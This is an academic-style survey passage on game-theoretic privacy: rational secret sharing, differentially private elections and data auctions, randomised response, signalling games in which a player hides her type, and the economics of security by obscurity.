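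Halpern and Teague describe how a party can gain by lying even if a trusted third party does the calculation. Suppose each party has a private bit and the result is whether the number of ones is odd or even. A party that reports the wrong bit makes the announced result wrong, and only that party knows to reverse it. Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz worked out which functions of yes-or-no inputs give parties a reason to report truthfully to such a third party when each wants to learn the result and keep it from the others.

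In *Fair Computation with Rational Players*, Groce and Katz (2012) consider two parties who would each strictly lose by deviating if a trusted party did the calculation. They prove that there is a cryptographic protocol that both have reason to follow without a trusted party. The protocol gives each party a series of values, which are guesses until a secret round and the correct result from then on. Neither party can tell when that round has come.

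Groce and Katz were responding to a 2011 negative result by Gilad Asharov, Ran Canetti and Carmit Hazay. In that paper's example, two parties want to know whether the sum of their two random bits is odd or even. A party gets 1 if it alone is right, −1 if only the other is right, and 0 otherwise. Asharov and colleagues showed that rational parties would not follow any protocol that gives the right answer more than half the time. Groce and Katz point out that these parties have no reason to calculate anything. If both guess, each has an expected payoff of 0, the same as if both learned the answer.

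Now suppose both parties get 1/2 when both are right. A party that quits before the secret round leaves both guessing and expects 1/8. One that quits in the secret round is right while the other has to guess, and expects 3/4. Quitting is therefore worthwhile only if the chance that the secret round has just come is above 3/5, and a protocol can easily keep it below that. This assumes that a party can quit but cannot lie about its bit. If it can lie, it can be right alone and get 1, so honesty would not be worthwhile even with the trusted party.

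Groce and Katz's equilibrium is also Bayesian. It depends on the payoffs and on the distribution of the inputs, which both parties know. Groce and Katz stress that a protocol may be fair in this sense for one set of payoffs and not for another. Later papers that cite Asharov and Lindell study game-theoretic fairness in other tasks, including tossing a coin and electing a leader among many parties.

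How restrictive it is to require a bound on *U*⁺ depends on what the secret is for. *Realistic versus Rational Secret Sharing* argues that Halpern and Teague's preferences suit only a good that is rivalrous (one person's use leaves less for others) and excludable (its holder can keep others out), such as the combination of a safe full of cash, but not the key to a public archive. If everyone benefits equally as soon as anyone learns the secret, then *U*⁺, *U* and *U*⁻⁻ are equal. Sending a share then never hurts a party and helps whenever the other party stays silent, which reverses the original problem.

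## Voting and data collection when privacy concerns are unknown

Voters and survey respondents also care about who learns their secrets, but these secrets are facts about themselves. A voter may want a candidate to win and still not want an employer to find out. The voter's type consists of a preference between the candidates and how strongly the voter wants to keep it private, and the designer of the election knows neither.

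Even a secret ballot can reveal votes, because the result depends on them. If three people vote and everyone knows that two of them disagreed, the result reveals the third vote. Adding randomness to the count would make the third vote harder to infer. But it would also make that vote matter less, and a voter whose vote hardly matters has little reason to cast it honestly.

### Differential privacy

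Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith gave this kind of cover an exact definition in 2006. A mechanism *M* takes everyone's reports and produces an outcome, partly at random. It is ε-differentially private if, for every person *i*, any two reports $t_i$ and $t_i'$ that the person could make, every combination $t_{-i}$ of the others' reports and every outcome *o*,

$$\Pr[M(t_i,t_{-i})=o]\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(t_i',t_{-i})=o].$$

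At ε = 0, a person's report has no effect on the outcome. At ε = 0.1, changing one report changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most about 1.105.

The definition also limits what anyone can learn from the outcome. Suppose an observer knows all the other votes and thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the remaining voter prefers A. With ε = 0.1, the result of the election can move this estimate only to between 36 and 44 per cent. The same proportional limit holds whatever the observer believed beforehand. Ghosh and Roth (2011) explain in *Selling Privacy at Auction* that it also applies to later events that depend on the outcome. If a medical study is differentially private with ε = 0.1, using a person's data in it can't raise their risk of being refused health insurance by more than about a tenth of what it was.

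### Lying becomes nearly useless, and so does honesty

In 2007 McSherry and Kunal Talwar observed that differential privacy also weakens the incentive to lie, so differentially private mechanisms are approximately truthful. For example, if a person's payoffs are between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.1, a false report can raise their expected payoff by at most $e^{0.1}-1$, or about 0.105.

Chen, Chong and colleagues (2012), in *Truthful Mechanisms for Agents that Value Privacy*, recount an objection by Nissim, Rann Smorodinsky and Moshe Tennenholtz. Differential privacy limits the gain from honesty as well as the gain from lying, so even a weak reason to lie can outweigh the reason to be honest, and lying can even be a dominant strategy. Suppose a software company asks buyers what they would pay, then draws a whole-number price at which anyone may buy, favouring prices that would earn more according to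 the reports. A buyer with value 10 who reports 9 makes a price of 10 slightly less likely and every other price slightly more likely. The buyer gains nothing at a price of 10 and something at any lower price, so reporting 9 is better than reporting 10 whatever the others report.

David Xiao then built mechanisms that are both differentially private and exactly truthful, but he showed that people who care about privacy may still lie to them. Exact truthfulness allows honesty and lying to be equally good, and in that case the slightest concern for privacy can make lying the better choice.

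### An election with a noisy count

Chen and colleagues include the concern for privacy in the payoffs and look for a mechanism that is truthful all the same. Their election between candidates A and B has three steps:

1. Count A's lead over B, which is negative if B is ahead.
2. Draw a whole number *r* at random, with probability proportional to $e^{-\varepsilon|r|/2}$, and keep it secret.
3. Declare A the winner if the lead is at least *r*, and B otherwise. Publish only the winner's name.

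The count is ε-differentially private because one switched vote changes the lead by two, and the probabilities of neighbouring values of *r* differ by a factor of $e^{\varepsilon/2}$. (Chen and colleagues print ε in place of ε/2, but that gives a guarantee of only 2ε.)

A voter's payoff is the sum of two parts. The first depends on who wins, and the voter gets *g* more if the preferred candidate does. The second depends on what the result reveals about the voter, and can be positive if the information is flattering. Chen and colleagues assume only that the second part is small when the voter had little influence on the result. In an ε-differentially private election, its size is at most $F(e^{\varepsilon})$, where the function *F* may differ between voters and $F(e^{\varepsilon})$ goes to zero as ε does.

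The privacy part depends on the result, the counting rule and the other votes, but not on how the voter actually voted, because observers never see that. Nissim, Orlandi and Smorodinsky (2018), in *Privacy-Aware Mechanism Design*, defend this kind of assumption with an example. Alice asks Bob whether he wants his sandwich on rye or wholewheat, and she considers both equally likely. She hears each answer half the time whether Bob answers honestly or at random. Alice can't tell the difference, so it makes little sense to say that Bob loses his privacy in one case and keeps it in the other.

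The proof that honesty is best fixes a voter who prefers A, all the other votes and the number *r*.

- If the voter's choice does not change the winner, both parts of the payoff are the same either way, and the voter is indifferent.
- If it does change the winner, the honest vote elects A and the dishonest one elects B, since a vote for A can only help A. Honesty then gains *g*. The privacy part is at most $F(e^{\varepsilon})$ in size under either winner, so it can favour lying by at most twice that.

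Honest voting is therefore a dominant strategy if

$$g\;\ge\;2F(e^{\varepsilon}).$$

This holds for every value of *r*, so voters do not have to average over the noise. It also answers the objection about small incentives. If A leads by 550 votes to 450 and ε = 0.1, one vote decides the result with a probability of about 1 in 2,900, so the expected gain from honesty is tiny. But a lie affects the voter's privacy payoff only in those cases, so the expected gain from lying shrinks by the same factor, and the comparison between *g* and $2F(e^{\varepsilon})$ stays the same.

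### What the designer still has to know

Let *v* measure a voter's concern for privacy, so that the privacy part is at most *v*ε in size. With *g* = 1, the condition becomes *v* ≤ 1/(2ε). The table shows the effects of different choices of ε in an election with 1,000 voters.

| ε | Largest *v* covered | Chance that the minority candidate wins at 520–480 | At 550–450 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | below 0.01% | below 0.01% |
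| 0.1 | 5 | 6.6% | 0.3% |
| 0.02 | 25 | 33% | 18% |

More noise protects more voters but makes a wrong result more likely. That risk shrinks as the electorate grows. With 100,000 voters split 52 to 48, even ε = 0.02 leaves practically no chance of a wrong result. Chen and colleagues prove that the expected number of voters who get their preferred candidate is within 1/ε of the maximum, however many people vote.

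A voter with *v* below the limit does not need to know how the others will vote, how much they care about privacy, how many of them there are or what observers believed beforehand. The voter's choice depends only on the first part of its type. Only the designer needs to know anything about the second part, and a bound is enough, like the bound on *U*⁺ in Gordon and Katz's protocol.

If the bound is wrong, some voters may lie. Take a voter with *v* = 10 and ε = 0.1 who prefers A but would hate to be seen as an A supporter. In a close election, this voter could lose up to 1 in privacy if A wins and gain up to 1 if B wins. A swing of 2 outweighs *g* = 1, so the voter would vote for B. Honesty is still a dominant strategy for the other voters, but the dishonest votes can affect the result. The condition also excludes voters who do not care who wins, because their *g* is zero and any concern for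 privacy determines their vote.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption about privacy has limits. If an observer knows that everyone in a village votes alike, the winner's name almost certainly reveals every vote, even though each vote had hardly any influence. A small change in beliefs can also have large consequences, for example if it moves a job applicant down one place in a ranking and they don't get the job as a result.

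Payments make the bound much stricter. Chen and colleagues extend their method to choices among several public projects, where participants pay according to their effect on others. These payments also reveal information. Honesty is then best only on average over the noise, but it is still best whatever the others report. Suppose there are three projects, each worth a whole number from 0 to 10 to each participant. To cover everyone with *v* up to 5, ε must be about 0.0016, whereas 0.1 was enough in the election.

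### Buying data from people who value privacy

Voters care about the result, and the designer can use this to offset their concern for privacy. People who supply data to a researcher often have no such stake, so the researcher has to pay them. Ghosh and Roth consider a researcher who wants to estimate how many of *n* people have some yes-or-no trait, such as an embarrassing illness. A hospital already holds this information, so nobody can lie about it. But each person has a private valuation *v*, and loses *v*ε if the researcher uses their data in an ε-differentially private way.

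A researcher who wants an accurate count has to buy data from most of the population. Suppose that more than α*n* people each have a privacy loss ε below 1/(α*n*). At least half of them have the same answer. If α*n*/2 of those people switched to the opposite answer, the true count would change by α*n*/2, but the probability of any set of estimates would fall by a factor of at most $e^{1/2}$. An estimate that was less than α*n*/4 from the old count with probability 2/3 would still be that close to it with probability at least 0.4, so it would be too far from the new count more than a third of the time. To come within 500 of the truth in a town of 10,000 with probability 2/3, a researcher must therefore buy at least 0.0005 units of ε from at least 8,000 people. Drawing a random sample does not avoid this, because everyone who might be in the sample bears some privacy loss.

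Ghosh and Roth show that a simple auction comes close to this minimum. For the same accuracy, it buys about 0.0032 units of ε from each of the 9,688 people with the lowest valuations. It counts half of the remaining 312 people as having the illness and adds noise to the total. Each seller receives the amount that the excluded person with the lowest valuation would have needed. If that person's valuation is $312 per unit of ε, each seller receives about $1 and the total payment is about $9,688. As in Vickrey's auction, a seller's report doesn't affect the price they receive, so honest reporting is a dominant strategy. A second auction starts with a fixed budget and buys from as many people as it can afford.

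These results assume that a person loses exactly *v*ε, but most people could at best name an upper limit on their loss. Someone might report a valuation of 400 because the loss could be as high as $1.28. If they would really lose only $0.50, they would do better to report a lower valuation and collect the $1.

### When the valuation is sensitive too

The auctions also treat the valuations themselves as harmless to reveal. In Ghosh and Roth's example, Alice visits an oncologist and afterwards asks a much higher price for her medical data. Anyone who learns the new price can guess why. Suppose a mechanism must protect valuations too, valuations can be arbitrarily high, and participation is voluntary, meaning that payments always cover people's privacy loss. Ghosh and Roth prove that no such mechanism can guarantee an error smaller than *n*/2, the error guaranteed by always guessing *n*/2.

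For the proof, suppose that for a given set of answers the estimate is below *n*/2 with probability at least 1/2. (If not, the same argument works with yes and no swapped.) If everyone answered yes, an accurate mechanism would have to give an estimate above *n*/2 with probability at least 2/3. Changing all the answers can multiply a probability by at most *e* to the power of the sum of everyone's ε, so this sum must be at least ln(4/3), or about 0.29, whatever the valuations are.

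Suppose everyone has a valuation of at least $1 million. The total payment must then be at least $287,000, so the probability of a lower total is zero. But differential privacy lets probabilities change only by a finite factor, so an outcome with probability zero under one set of reports has probability zero under all of them. The researcher would have to pay at least $287,000 even if nobody minded. The same argument works for any valuation, however large, so no finite payment is enough.

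This proof relies on the total payment being public and on the strictness of "probability zero". Nissim, Vadhan and Xiao (2018), in *Redrawing the Boundaries on Purchasing Data from Privacy-Sensitive Individuals*, prove a version without either assumption. Only the estimate is public, and only people with a valuation of zero have to report it truthfully. The proof starts with a population in which everyone's answer is no and every valuation is zero. *P* is the most that anyone receives when all valuations are zero. The proof then changes one person's answer to yes and their valuation to an enormous number. The mechanism can't pay this person more than *P*, because otherwise people with a valuation of zero would claim the enormous number too. But someone with such a valuation accepts *P* only if their data hardly affect the estimate. Setting the valuation back to zero while keeping the answer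 yes also hardly affects the estimate. Repeating this for everyone turns all the answers from no to yes in 2*n* steps. Together, these steps shift the probabilities of the estimates by less than 1/3, but an accurate mechanism would have to shift them by at least that much.

The truthfulness requirement is essential because if a researcher asked for each person's valuation and paid them *v*ε, everyone would exaggerate.

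### A ceiling on valuations, or a link to the data

Nissim, Orlandi and Smorodinsky avoid the impossibility by setting a ceiling, $v_{max}$. Honesty is a dominant strategy for everyone below it, and the rest receive differential privacy but no guarantee that honesty is best for them. In one example, a publisher asks readers which of its magazines they prefer and gives each reader a free copy of the one they name. A reader who names the wrong magazine loses at least *g* in reading pleasure and can gain at most *v*ε in privacy, so honesty is best if

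$$\varepsilon<\frac{g}{v_{max}}.$$

The ceiling can rise with the number of people. With a million readers, two magazines and *g* = 1, the publisher could set $v_{max}$ at 1,000 and ε just below 0.001. If no more than 1,000 readers are above the ceiling, then with a probability of about 99 per cent the poll will name a magazine within about 11,200 readers (1.1 per cent of the total) of the more popular one. The publisher does not need to know the distribution of valuations, as long as few of them are very high. If the valuations come from a distribution with a finite mean, the share of people above the ceiling goes to zero as the ceiling rises.

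Ghosh and Roth had already pointed out that a ceiling can bias the data. People whose valuations are above it stay away or give unreliable answers, and they may differ from the rest in what the researcher wants to measure. An auction was supposed to remove this bias.

Nissim, Vadhan and Xiao use a fact about many kinds of sensitive data, which is that one answer is more sensitive than the other. People with HIV usually care more about the privacy of their HIV status than people without it. They assume that people object to revealing their valuation only insofar as it suggests that they have the sensitive answer, and that a higher valuation always points in that direction. The researcher sets a budget *B* and offers everyone *B*/*n*. The mechanism treats people in one of two ways:

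- If 2ε*v* is at most *B*/*n*, it pays the person and counts their true answer.
- If 2ε*v* is higher, it pays nothing and counts the answer as no.

The mechanism then adds noise to the total and publishes it. People with high valuations lose no privacy, because the mechanism counts them as "no" whether or not they have the illness. Everyone can therefore take part without loss. Honesty is a dominant strategy for people in the first group, since misreporting their valuation could cost them *B*/*n* and improve their privacy by at most 2ε*v*. The condition has the same form as the one for the election, with the payment in place of *g*.

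For 10,000 people, a budget of $10,000 and ε = 0.01, the mechanism covers valuations up to 50. The noise is below 300 with at least 90 per cent probability. If 200 people with the illness have valuations above 50, the estimate will be about 200 too low, in addition to the noise. Paying more would reduce this error, but Nissim, Vadhan and Xiao prove that no mechanism with finite payments can eliminate it for all valuations, even under their assumption. The assumption fails if people consider their valuation private for its own sake.

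Lisa Fleischer and Yu-Han Lyu rely on beliefs again, assuming that everyone knows how valuations are distributed among people with each answer. Their mechanism is accurate and voluntary, but honesty is only a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, and the mechanism fails if the designer has the wrong distributions. Katrina Ligett and Aaron Roth, in *Take it or Leave it* (2012), make take-it-or-leave-it offers that do not require knowing the distributions. Their mechanism works even if people can lie about their data, because the expected gain from lying is very small, but it does not compensate people with very high valuations.

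Recent designs mostly ask people for their valuations, as Ghosh and Roth did. *Privacy as Commodity* (2026) describes an auction in which a buyer with a fixed budget pays people to contribute data to a shared machine-learning model. It requires honesty to be a dominant strategy both for a person's valuation and for the amount of ε they are willing to sell. *Selling Privacy in Blockchain Transactions* (2025) considers a two-sided market where traders bid for information about pending transactions and users state what revealing it would cost them. Honesty should be dominant on both sides, and the traders' payments should exactly cover what the users receive. In either market, a high asking price could reveal as much as Alice's.

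### Do people report more honestly?

The best field evidence comes from a clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh. Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, surveyed 2,245 workers at two of its plants by telephone about harassment by their supervisors. They asked some workers directly and told others that the survey would automatically record two out of every ten answers as complaints, whatever the worker said, so a supervisor who saw a recorded complaint could not be sure the worker had made it. Researchers can remove the automatic complaints from the totals because they know how many there are.

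This increased reports of physical harassment by 290 per cent, from 1.5 to roughly 6 per cent of workers. Reports of sexual harassment rose by 271 per cent, from 1.8 to roughly 7 per cent, and reports of threats by 45 per cent, from 9.9 to roughly 14 per cent. Building rapport with workers before the questions, or not asking which team they belonged to, had only weak effects. Nobody could check the answers, so interpreting the increase as greater honesty assumes that workers do not invent complaints.

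The method does not meet the definition of differential privacy, because a recorded "no" proves that the worker did not complain. The protection for those who complain also depends on what others do. If 6 per cent of workers complain, about 24 per cent of the recorded complaints are real. If 30 per cent complain, 68 per cent are real, and a supervisor has much better grounds for suspecting any worker with a recorded complaint. A worker who fears retaliation therefore needs a belief about how many colleagues will complain, whereas a differentially private survey would limit what an answer reveals regardless of that number.

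Randomising answers can make people more honest, but the noise also destroys some information. In the laboratory, Blume, Lai and Lim (2013), in *Eliciting Private Information with Noise*, found that randomisation made people tell the truth significantly more often but reduced the total information their answers conveyed.

Experiments with differential privacy itself have found smaller effects. *Towards Effective Differential Privacy Communication for Users' Data Sharing Decision and Comprehension* (2020) reports an online experiment with 598 participants in which 65.3 per cent of those who read a description of differential privacy showed trust in a health app's data collection, compared with 50.5 per cent of those who read only about the benefits of sharing. These figures do not measure whether participants would report their data honestly.

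*Privacy Elasticity* (Dekel, Cummings and colleagues, 2026) measures how privacy affects contributions to a common fund. In groups of eight, each of the 328 subjects divided $10 between themselves and the fund, and an experimenter later announced a noisy version of each person's choice to the group. Subjects gave slightly more when the announcements were more accurate. A 1 per cent increase in $e^{\varepsilon}$, which means less privacy, raised contributions by 0.07 per cent. At that rate, doubling $e^{\varepsilon}$ would raise them by about 5 per cent. A 1 per cent increase in the price of giving lowered contributions by 0.23 per cent.

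It is also doubtful that a person has a single valuation of privacy for a designer to cap. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026) reviews an early study in which participants were highly concerned about privacy, yet almost 90 per cent agreed to give their name and address for a loyalty card. People demand far more to give up their data than they would pay to protect it, and the gap is larger than for any other good. A researcher who buys data has to pay the amount people demand, so a ceiling based on what they would pay for protection would be too low.

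Designers may also have little reason to offer privacy. Dekel and colleagues analyse a firm that wants to know how many of its devices are defective and asks owners to run a test that sends back a noisy result. More privacy persuades more owners to take part but makes each result less informative. Suppose that about half the devices are defective and that each test reports the device's true status with probability $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$. Strengthening privacy by lowering $e^{\varepsilon}$ from 3 to 2 would then require 2.25 times as many participants for the same accuracy. Dekel and colleagues conclude that a firm that cares only about accuracy will offer privacy only if participation responds very strongly to it, and that regulators may otherwise have to require it.

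## A game in which a player hides her type

The voters and survey respondents in the last section dislike disclosure at a rate *v*, and those models do not explain where *v* comes from. *Privacy and Mechanism Design* (2013) lists among its open questions whether a model could derive people's value for privacy from their situation. Chen, Sheffet and Vadhan (2014), in *Privacy Games*, try this with a player who has no taste for privacy but loses money if someone guesses her type. (Chen and Vadhan had also worked on the election with the noisy count.)

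### The coupon game

A car insurer, A, offers a driver, B, a free coupon for either an eyewear shop or a car race. B has poor eyesight or a love of speed, and A wants to know which so that it can raise her premium.

1. A lottery draws B's type, eyewear or racing, and only B learns it.
2. B asks for one of the coupons. It is worth ρ to her if it matches her type and nothing otherwise.
3. A sees the request and guesses B's type. If the guess is right, B pays A 1.

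Suppose first that the two types are equally likely and that ρ is below 1. In equilibrium, B can't always ask for the coupon she wants, because A would then always guess right. She would get ρ − 1, which is negative, when she could get 0 by asking for the other coupon. She can't always ask for the other coupon either, because A would again always guess right, and she would do better to ask for the one she wants.

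In the symmetric equilibrium, B asks for her preferred coupon half the time, and A guesses the type that matches the request with probability (1 + ρ)/2. If ρ is 0.4, this probability is 0.7, and neither player can gain by changing:

- If B asks for the coupon she wants, she gets 0.4 and expects to pay 0.7. If she asks for the other, she gets nothing and expects to pay 0.3. Both choices leave her with −0.3.
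- Each request is equally likely to come from either type, so any guess by A is right half the time.

Each player's probabilities keep the other indifferent. A gains nothing by offering the coupon, since it would be right half the time anyway, but B's expected loss falls from 0.5 to 0.3. If the coupon's value ρ rises to 0.8, A goes along with the request 90 per cent of the time instead of 70, but B still asks for her preferred coupon half the time. She asks for it every time only when ρ is above 1.

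There are other equilibria. A is indifferent whenever both types ask for the eyewear coupon with the same probability. For example, both types could ask for it every time, as long as A's probabilities of going along with the two requests add up to 1 + ρ.

### Why the equilibrium depends on beliefs

A's payoff depends on B's type, so this game has interdependent values. By the every-prior theorem, A would guess correctly at each type in any equilibrium that held under every prior. B's request would then have to reveal her type, and she would not make such a request if ρ is below 1. If the coupon is worth at least 1 to both types, it is an equilibrium under every prior for B to ask for what she wants and A to believe her.

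When ρ is below 1, a small change in the prior breaks the half-and-half equilibrium. If the eyewear type is slightly more common, A does best to guess "eyewear" after every request, so B can safely ask for whatever she likes.

Let *D* be the probability of the eyewear type. Let *p* be the probability that an eyewear type asks for the eyewear coupon, and *q* the probability that a racing type asks for the race coupon. A is indifferent after both requests only if

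$$Dp=(1-D)(1-q)\quad\text{and}\quad D(1-p)=(1-D)q.$$

Adding the two equations gives *D* = 1 − *D*, so this is possible only when the types are equally likely.

Now let *D* be 3/4. A can't believe every request, because a type whose coupon is worth less than 1 would then ask for the other one. A can't ignore requests for the race coupon either, because B would then have no reason to hide her type, and such a request would be good evidence of it. In equilibrium, A therefore always guesses "eyewear" after a request for the eyewear coupon. After a request for the race coupon, A is indifferent and guesses "racing" with some probability *y*.

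An eyewear type gets ρ − 1 by asking for the eyewear coupon and *y* − 1 by asking for the other, so she is indifferent if *y* equals her ρ. A racing type gets ρ − *y* by asking for the race coupon and 0 by asking for the other, so she is also indifferent if *y* equals her ρ. If the two types have different values of ρ, *y* cannot equal both, so at least one type acts deterministically.

| Value to the eyewear type | Value to the racing type | Eyewear type asks for the eyewear coupon | Racing type asks for the race coupon |
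|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.6 | two thirds of the time | always |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | always | never |

If *D* were 0.6 instead of 3/4, the two thirds in the first row would fall to one third. If the coupons are worth the same to both types, both types can still randomise. For example, when *D* is 3/4, each can ask for her preferred coupon three quarters of the time.

### Pooling and separating equilibria

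The coupon game is a signalling game, in which a sender with a private type sends a message and a receiver responds to it. In a separating equilibrium, each type sends a different message, so the receiver learns the type. In a pooling equilibrium, all types send the same message, so the receiver learns nothing. Many equilibria are in between, such as the one in the first row of the table, where a request for the eyewear coupon reveals the type and a request for the race coupon leaves A with even odds.

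The second row is a pooling equilibrium. Everyone asks for the eyewear coupon and A learns nothing, although nobody randomises and no mechanism adds noise. The racing type never gets the coupon she wants. The eyewear type always gets hers but still loses 1, because A guesses the more common type. Pooling prevents A from learning anything new, but it doesn't help a player whose type A could already guess.

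A pooling equilibrium also depends on how the receiver would interpret a message that nobody sends. If A took a surprising request for the race coupon as a sign of poor eyesight, racing types would start asking for it. Theorists often choose among such equilibria by asking which type would gain most from sending the unexpected message. *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games* (2025) points out that this method suits players who want to reveal their type, and proposes a criterion that also accounts for players who want to hide it by pooling.

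In *Truth Revelation, Information Hiding, or Misinformation*, Kazıklı, Gezici and Yüksel (2026) distinguish two ways a sender can hide her type. She can send one message for several types, which they call truthful, or she can randomise, which they call misinformation because the sender deliberately confuses the receiver. They study senders who commit to a policy in advance, and if the sender's and receiver's interests are completely opposed, the best policy reveals nothing. In the coupon game, A and B have opposed interests only after the request, and a coupon that is worth enough gives B a reason to reveal something.

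### Randomised response and other payments

Randomised response is a survey method that Stanley Warner proposed in 1965. Each respondent gives the true answer to a yes-or-no question with a fixed probability above one half, and otherwise gives the opposite answer. Suppose the probability is 3/4 and 40 per cent of respondents say yes. If the true answer is yes for a share *f* of them, the expected share of yes answers is 0.25 + 0.5*f*, so the researcher estimates *f* at 30 per cent. A single answer doesn't prove what the respondent's true answer is, because each answer is at most three times as likely under one truth as under the other. This makes the method differentially private, with *e*^ε = 3.

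Chen and colleagues ask when a player who cares only about money would choose to behave like this. They first replace A's guess with a stated probability *x* that B is the racing type. B pays 4*x* − 2*x*² if she is and 2 − 2*x*² if she is not. This is a proper scoring rule, so A expects to earn the most by stating its true belief.

If the types are equally likely, B asks for the coupon she wants with probability (2 + ρ)/4, which is 0.6 when ρ is 0.4. A then believes that the request is honest with probability 0.6. B pays 1.68 when A gives her true type a probability of 0.6 and 1.28 when A gives it 0.4, and the difference equals the value of the coupon. With a logarithmic scoring rule instead, B's behaviour is ε-differentially private with ε equal to ρ.

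If one type is more common, that type asks honestly more often. Suppose 60 per cent of drivers are the eyewear type and the coupon is worth 1. Under the first scoring rule, eyewear types ask for their preferred coupon 87.5 per cent of the time and racing types only about 56 per cent. A is then 75 per cent sure of B's type after either request. Most requests are for the eyewear coupon, so more of them must be lies to keep A equally unsure, and those lies must come from the smaller group. If the coupon is worth less than 0.4, everyone asks for the eyewear coupon.

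The next version goes back to A's simple guess but lets the coupon's value vary from driver to driver. For both types, the value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2. Suppose 3/4 of drivers are the eyewear type. A then guesses "racing" after half of the requests for the race coupon. Drivers who value the coupon at more than 0.5 ask for the one they want, and the rest ask for the other. No driver randomises, but A knows only that three quarters of each type are honest, so to A their requests look the same as randomised response. Chen and colleagues think a similar threshold explains why people hide a medical condition from strangers but tell their doctor, from whom they have much more to gain.

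In the last version, A may also opt out of guessing. Suppose that the types are equally likely, a right guess still earns A 1, and a wrong guess makes it pay B 2. If the coupon is worth ρ < 3, the only equilibrium is for B to ask for her preferred coupon two thirds of the time. A's expected gain from guessing the type that the request suggests is then 2/3 · 1 − 1/3 · 2 = 0, so it is willing to opt out. It makes that guess with probability ρ/3 and otherwise opts out. If the coupon is worth more than 3, B always asks for the one she wants. Exact randomised response requires a particular balance between the stakes and the prior. For other stakes, the two types may randomise to different degrees, or one of them may not randomise at all.

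### When the dislike of disclosure is part of the payoff

Ghosh and Roth's model of privacy makes a simpler prediction. Suppose B loses *v*ε if her behaviour is ε-differentially private, and chooses her strategy before she learns her type. Chen and colleagues prove that, if the coupons are valuable enough to both types, she uses randomised response even when one type is more common. When the types are equally likely and the coupons equally valuable, she asks for the one she wants with probability

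$$\frac12\left(1+\sqrt{1-\frac{4v}{\rho}}\right).$$

The table compares this prediction, for *v* = 0.08, with the equilibria of the coupon games when the types are equally likely.

| Source of B's loss | Honest requests if the coupon is worth 0.4 | If it is worth 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| A guesses | 50% | 50% |
| A guesses or opts out | 67% | 67% |
| A makes a forecast (first scoring rule) | 60% | 70% |
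| *v*ε, with *v* = 0.08 | 72% | 89% |

In the first two games, a better coupon changes only A's behaviour. The forecast comes closest to the last row, but only when the types are equally likely. Chen and colleagues conclude that none of their games fully reproduces the behaviour of a player with a built-in dislike of disclosure. So a designer who assumes a loss of *v*ε may predict the wrong behaviour if the real loss comes from what someone will do with the information.

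Built-in dislike also gives less definite predictions if each type chooses for itself after the lottery. The loss then also depends on what the other type does, so besides randomised response there are equilibria in which both types nearly always ask for the same coupon.

*Price of Privacy in the Keynesian Beauty Contest* (Elzayn and Schutzman, 2019) builds a dislike of revealing private information into a game with many players. Each player sees a public signal and a private one about an unknown quantity, such as the future sales of a product, and announces an estimate. Players want their estimates to be close to the truth and to the average estimate. Without privacy concerns, each announces a weighted average of the two signals. If the signals are equally reliable and both aims matter equally, the private signal gets a weight of 1/3, and anyone who knows this can work out the private signal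 exactly from the estimate and the public signal.

If players also lose when others can infer their private signals, they add random noise to their estimates in equilibrium. Elzayn and Schutzman call the resulting loss the price of privacy. They measure it for the players, who coordinate less well, and for an organisation that wants to combine the estimates. The loss is large when players care strongly about privacy and small when their signals are poor. Players who cared only about matching one another would repeat the public signal, so they would reveal nothing about their private signals and would not need to add noise.

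### Privacy rules that reveal more

A regulator who wants to protect consumers might require companies to add noise to the data they pass on. *The Strange Case of Privacy in Equilibrium Models* (Cummings, Ligett and colleagues, 2015) shows that the added noise can make the data reveal more, because consumers change their behaviour in response.

In their model, a consumer decides whether to buy a product at a price set by the seller. An advertiser then receives a report, correct with probability *q*, of whether she bought it, and shows her one of two advertisements. For example, one may be for a credit card with a low interest rate and the other for a card with a high rate. The advertiser wants to show the low-rate card only to creditworthy consumers, but every consumer prefers it. Consumers who value the product more are more likely to be creditworthy, so buying it is evidence of creditworthiness.

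In the worked example, the consumer's value for the product is uniform between 0 and 1 and equals her probability of being creditworthy. Seeing the better advertisement is worth 1 to her. In the equilibrium where the advertiser acts on the report, the seller charges *q*, and everyone who values the product at more than 1 − *q* buys it. Suppose also that the advertiser earns 1 for each consumer who sees the advertisement it would have chosen had it known her type, and nothing for any other consumer.

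| Report is correct | Consumers who buy | Chance of being creditworthy after a report of a purchase | After a report of no purchase | Advertiser chooses correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 75% | 75% | 57.5% | 37.5% | 59% |
| 90% | 90% | 54% | 30% | 57% |
| 100% | 100% | 50% | never happens | 50% |

When the report is always correct, everyone buys. Even a consumer who has no use for the product pays 1 for it, because otherwise she would lose the better advertisement. This is a pooling equilibrium, and the advertiser learns nothing. If a regulator requires noise that makes a quarter of the reports wrong, consumers gain less by hiding their types, and a quarter of them stop buying. The reports now carry some information about consumers' types, and the advertiser does better.

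Stronger privacy can also leave consumers worse off. Suppose the distribution of their values leads the seller to charge the same price whatever the noise, and most consumers buy. Less noise then makes a buyer more likely to see the better advertisement. A slight change in *q* can also create or eliminate an equilibrium in which the advertiser treats everyone alike. In these models, consumers care about privacy only because it affects which advertisement they see, so the value they put on it follows from the game and can be negative.

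### Hiding a system from hackers of unknown type

A player may also keep a secret because she doesn't know the types of those who might learn it. A software company that publishes how its system works helps well-meaning researchers find and report flaws, but it also helps criminals find and exploit them. Keeping the design secret to try to stop attackers is called security by obscurity. Security experts have long opposed it, and in 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs advised that a military cipher should remain safe even if the enemy obtained the system.

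Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, give what they describe as the first game-theoretic analysis of the question. Their simplest model has two hackers and two systems, one open and one closed. Each hacker is good or bad and has some level of skill, both of which are private information. A hacker may examine one system. Examining the open system costs nothing, while examining the closed one costs *k*. If both choose the same system, their skills determine each one's probability of finding the flaw first. Finding a flaw is worth more to a bad hacker, who can sell or exploit it, than to a good one, who reports it and may get a small payment.

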